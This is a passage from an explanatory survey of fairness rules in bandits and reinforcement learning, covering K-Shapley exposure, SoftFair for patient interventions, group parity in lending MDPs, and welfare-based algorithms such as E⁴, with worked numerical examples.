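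With f(μ) = e^(10μ), the same agent would arrive after about 22 steps. But if values range from 0 to 10, the ratio L/m in the regret bound for bandits rises from about 22,000 for e^μ to about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for e^(10μ). With a steep function, small differences in value change the shares a lot, so the agent needs very accurate estimates, much as it does under exact fairness.

### Choosing several options at once

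Many decisions involve picking a set, such as the users of a social network who will receive a free product to recommend, and often only the set's total effect is visible. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (Sharma, Jain and Dhamal, 2026) extends fairness of exposure to this case.

They measure merit by what an option adds to the sets it joins. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages this contribution over all the orders in which a full group could assemble. A learner with a budget of K can never observe larger sets, so the *K-Shapley value* φ uses only sets of up to K options. The probability that option i is in the chosen set is then

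π(i) = K · φᵢ / (sum of all φ)

Suppose the agent may choose two of A, B and C. If their values simply add up, their K-Shapley values φ are 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0, and their probabilities of being chosen are 0.74, 0.74 and 0.52. Now suppose A and B reach the same audience, so that choosing both brings only 10, while C's audience is separate. The K-Shapley values become 7.53, 7.43 and 7.00, which raises C's probability to 0.64 and lowers A's to 0.69 and B's to 0.68. Quality fairness could also account for such overlaps, but only by treating every set as a separate action.

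Learning is slower when the algorithm sees only totals. Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a fairness regret of lower order than T^(2/3) over T rounds, and their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

Proportional shares don't always exist when the agent picks more than one option. In the example where values add up, merits of e^μ would require picking A with probability 1.02. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) describes the same problem when one option's merit far exceeds the others'. Sharma and colleagues assume that no option is so dominant, which they consider realistic when there are many competitive candidates.

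### Sharing health workers' time among patients

Researchers have also used Q* in public health. Health workers can call or visit only a few patients a day, and each patient may start or stop taking their treatment whether or not anyone contacts them. Researchers model this as a *restless bandit*, in which every arm is a small MDP whose state keeps changing even when the agent doesn't choose that arm.

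The usual solution, the Whittle index, picks the patients whom an intervention would help most. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Varakantham, 2022) reports a simulation in which this left almost half of 100 patients without any intervention in 100 rounds. The paper therefore adapts the rule of Jabbari and colleagues. Its version, *soft fairness*, never favours one patient over another if choosing the other would bring more long-term reward.

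Their formula is stricter, because it allows one action to be at least as likely as another only if its Q* is at least as high. A better action must therefore be strictly more likely than a worse one. This rules out conditional discrimination, because an agent can no longer toss a coin whenever the disfavoured option is better. It also prevents the agent from ignoring everyone below the top few, since two actions of different value can't both have a probability of zero. But a learner with no data can't obey the formula, because it has no basis for making the better action more likely.

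Li and Varakantham avoid this problem by assuming that the transition probabilities are known. Their algorithm, SoftFair, calculates each patient's gain λ, the extra long-term reward from intervening. It then selects patients with probabilities proportional to e^(cλ), where a larger c puts more weight on the gain. With c = 1, three patients whose gains differ by the same amounts as the values of A, B and C would have chances of 51, 46 and 3 percent, the same as under exposure with f(μ) = e^μ.

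SoftFair may not satisfy the definition exactly, because it calculates future rewards for its own randomised policy, whereas Q* assumes optimal choices later. The two could rank patients differently when c is small.

Li and Varakantham tested SoftFair on simulated patients with sleep apnoea, using a published model of how consistently people use their breathing device. The agent could help 10 of 100 patients in each of 80 rounds. Benefit is scaled so that 0 is the result of no intervention and 100 is the result of a near-optimal policy without a fairness rule. The last column converts the entropy they report into the number of patients who would produce it if they shared the interventions equally.

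| Policy | Benefit | Equivalent number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 79 | 96 |
| Highest immediate gain | 98 | 14 |
| Random, weighted by immediate gain | 83 | 90 |
| SoftFair | 93 | 72 |

SoftFair spread its help about five times as widely as the policy that pursued immediate gains, for a loss of five points. However, the test was easy, because the simulated patients were so alike that random choice already achieved 79, and looking only one step ahead was close to optimal. In tests on synthetic patients, SoftFair also did better than the three other policies in the table.

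These experiments measure how much reward an informed agent loses by following a Q*-based rule, but not how long such a rule takes to learn. *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints* (Wang, Xiong and Li, 2023) uses a simpler rule for restless bandits with unknown dynamics, which guarantees every arm a minimum share of interventions in the long run. The algorithm's total lost reward and total fairness violations both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Because the rule doesn't compare values, it gives no more protection to a patient who would benefit greatly than to one who would hardly benefit.

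### Equal outcomes for groups

A bank may care more about lending to two communities at the same rate than about ranking two applicants correctly. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, define group rules of this kind for MDPs. They give applicants a reward separate from the bank's profit. In their main example, it is 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal. Their version of demographic parity requires the discounted average of this reward to be the same for both groups, up to a tolerance ε.

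If the dynamics are known and nobody changes group, the bank can find the best fair policy in polynomial time by linear programming. That policy may have to randomise. Unlike an exactly fair agent, the bank may also have to give up some profit permanently, because the most profitable policy might not treat the groups equally.

When the dynamics are unknown, Wen and colleagues have the bank start by offering loans at the same rate in every state, which is fair however people's circumstances change. After enough data, the bank switches to the best policy according to its estimates. With high probability, the bank satisfies the rule throughout, and its total loss over N applicants is of order N^(2/3).

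This guarantee assumes that the cautious policy tries every action in every state reasonably often. The required number of applicants grows with 1/λ₀², where λ₀ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. For example, in a chain of 20 decisions, an offer might lead forward in half the states and a refusal in the other half, with the wrong decision leading back to the start. A policy with the same offer rate in every state completes the chain with a probability of at most about one in a million, so 1/λ₀² is around 10¹². The problem that slows learning under exact fairness therefore remains, because it makes λ₀ very small.

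In simulations based on US credit scores, the bank's dynamics were known and ε was 0.1:

| Lending policy | Bank's reward | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule, race hidden | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Fair if decisions had no later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same offer rate in every state | 10.00 | 0 |

Parity within the tolerance reduced the bank's reward by only 0.3 percent. The cautious policy, which a bank would have to use while learning, reduced it by about 4 percent. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Wen and colleagues chose several parameters by hand, including how much a refusal damages an applicant's later ability to repay.

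An average over time can hide unequal treatment at particular moments. If a bank served only one group in the first year and only the other in the second, the two groups' undiscounted averages over both years would be equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires equal approval rates across groups at every step, either among all applicants or among the qualified ones.

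Deng and colleagues' learner adds an optimism bonus to uncertain rewards and gradually tightens the fairness constraint. After k episodes, both the lost reward and the fairness violation are of order k^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so cutting the violation to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many episodes. Early applicants have no firm protection. The analysis also assumes that every state can lead directly to every other with at least some fixed probability, which excludes any chain of states.

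None of these group rules stops a bank from picking the weaker of two applicants in the same group. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) combines merit with equality between groups by ranking each candidate only against their own group. A candidate who is better than 90 percent of group B would beat one who is better than 80 percent of group A, even if the candidate from group A had the higher expected reward. This partly answers Fleisher's objection to merit, because a disadvantage that lowers everyone's reward in a group doesn't change their ranks.

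Ranking candidates within their own group also makes exploration easier. If groups are independent and rewards vary continuously, the highest-ranked candidate is equally likely to come from any group, so a fair employer keeps hiring from all of them. The algorithm of Grazzi and colleagues can therefore always choose the candidate who seems to rank highest, without a separate exploration phase. Its total shortfall in rank after T rounds is of order K³ + √(dT), up to logarithms, for K candidates per round and d features. But this guarantee requires that the employer's choices not affect who applies later, so it doesn't cover the technical college that improves when firms recruit there.

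### Welfare instead of comparisons

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*, drop both parity and the comparison of actions. Each of g groups has its own reward and therefore its own long-term value under a policy, V₁ to V_g. A welfare function combines these into one number, which the agent tries to maximise. One family of such functions is the power mean:

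W = ( (V₁ᵖ + … + V_gᵖ) / g )^(1/p)

At p = 1, welfare is the ordinary average across groups. Lower values of p give more weight to groups that have less, and as p approaches −∞, only the worst-off group counts. A policy that gives two groups 9 and 1 has a welfare of 5 at p = 1, 1.8 at p = −1, and 1 in the limit. A policy that gives them 4 each has a welfare of 4 in all three cases.

Whether an individual action is fair then depends on the rest of the policy. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 only to the first group, and another gives 1 only to the second. To help the worse-off group as much as possible, the agent should choose between them with equal probability. If the first group started with an advantage, the agent should be more likely to choose the second action. Neither action is a mistake on its own, so Cousins and colleagues judge whole policies from a given starting state.

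Their algorithm E⁴ ("Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit") adapts E³. In each state it either takes an exploration action or proposes a policy. With probability at least 1−δ, every policy it proposes is within ε of the highest possible welfare, even if someone changes the welfare function along the way. The total number of exploration actions is at most of order

S²A · ( x · log x / log(1/γ) )³ · log(SAg/δ), with x = λR/(ε(1−γ))

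where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the highest reward and λ limits how sharply welfare can react to a change in any group's value. This is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and the effective horizon.

For ten states, two actions, λ = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the expression without its last logarithm is about 2 × 10¹³ at γ = 0.9 and 6 × 10¹⁹ at γ = 0.99. The bound for Fair-E³ starts from 3 × 10²⁸ at γ = 0.9, and one factor in it alone grows by 27 orders of magnitude between the two discount factors. (The two algorithms use different standards of near-optimality, so only the growth is really comparable.)

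E⁴ therefore offers a positive answer to the open question, but it can learn quickly because its exploration actions don't have to be fair. It explores unknown states as E³ does, regardless of who is affected. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that exploration could unfairly harm some groups, the people Jabbari and colleagues wanted to protect, and they recommend monitoring it.

Even the final policy can violate the older rules. Suppose A and B benefit only one group, C benefits only another, and the agent makes a single choice. To maximise the expected value of the worse-off group, it should choose A with probability 0.41 and C with probability 0.59, which gives each group an expected value of 4.1. The agent is then more likely to choose C than A, although C brings 3.0 less in total. Quality fairness with Δ = 0.2 forbids this if Q* is the total reward. Someone who regards the actions as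 competing applicants will object to this policy, but someone concerned with what each group receives may find it fairer than always choosing A.

### What researchers choose in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on MDPs tends to start from welfare or group outcomes. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) lists the rule of Jabbari and colleagues among fairness notions that differ from its own. It also notes that the results for E⁴ hold mainly for MDPs small enough to store every state in a table, which seriously limits their use in practical systems.

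Another practical difficulty is that people disagree about how to weigh different interests, or change their minds. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) argue in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained for one fixed set of preferences doesn't generalize to users with different preferences, so they use welfare functions to learn a set of fair policies. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) adjust an agent after training, because earlier methods require knowing the preferences in advance and retraining the agent completely. Comparing Q* values lacks this flexibility, since changing whose interests count would require a new reward function and new values for every action.

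*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) shows that a standard optimistic algorithm with an initial exploration phase that adapts to the data is nearly optimal for a range of power means. But even in bandits, a learner that maximizes welfare needs more samples when the fairness criterion is stricter.

Researchers still use merit-based rules in settings where choices don't change the environment. Sharma and colleagues prefer shares based on merit to guaranteed minimum quotas because someone has to set a quota for each option in advance, and quotas mean little when there are thousands of options. Zhang and Wang forbid favouring a worse arm in any round. This sacrifices little reward in their setting because the learner doesn't face the long routes that make learning so slow under per-decision fairness in an MDP.
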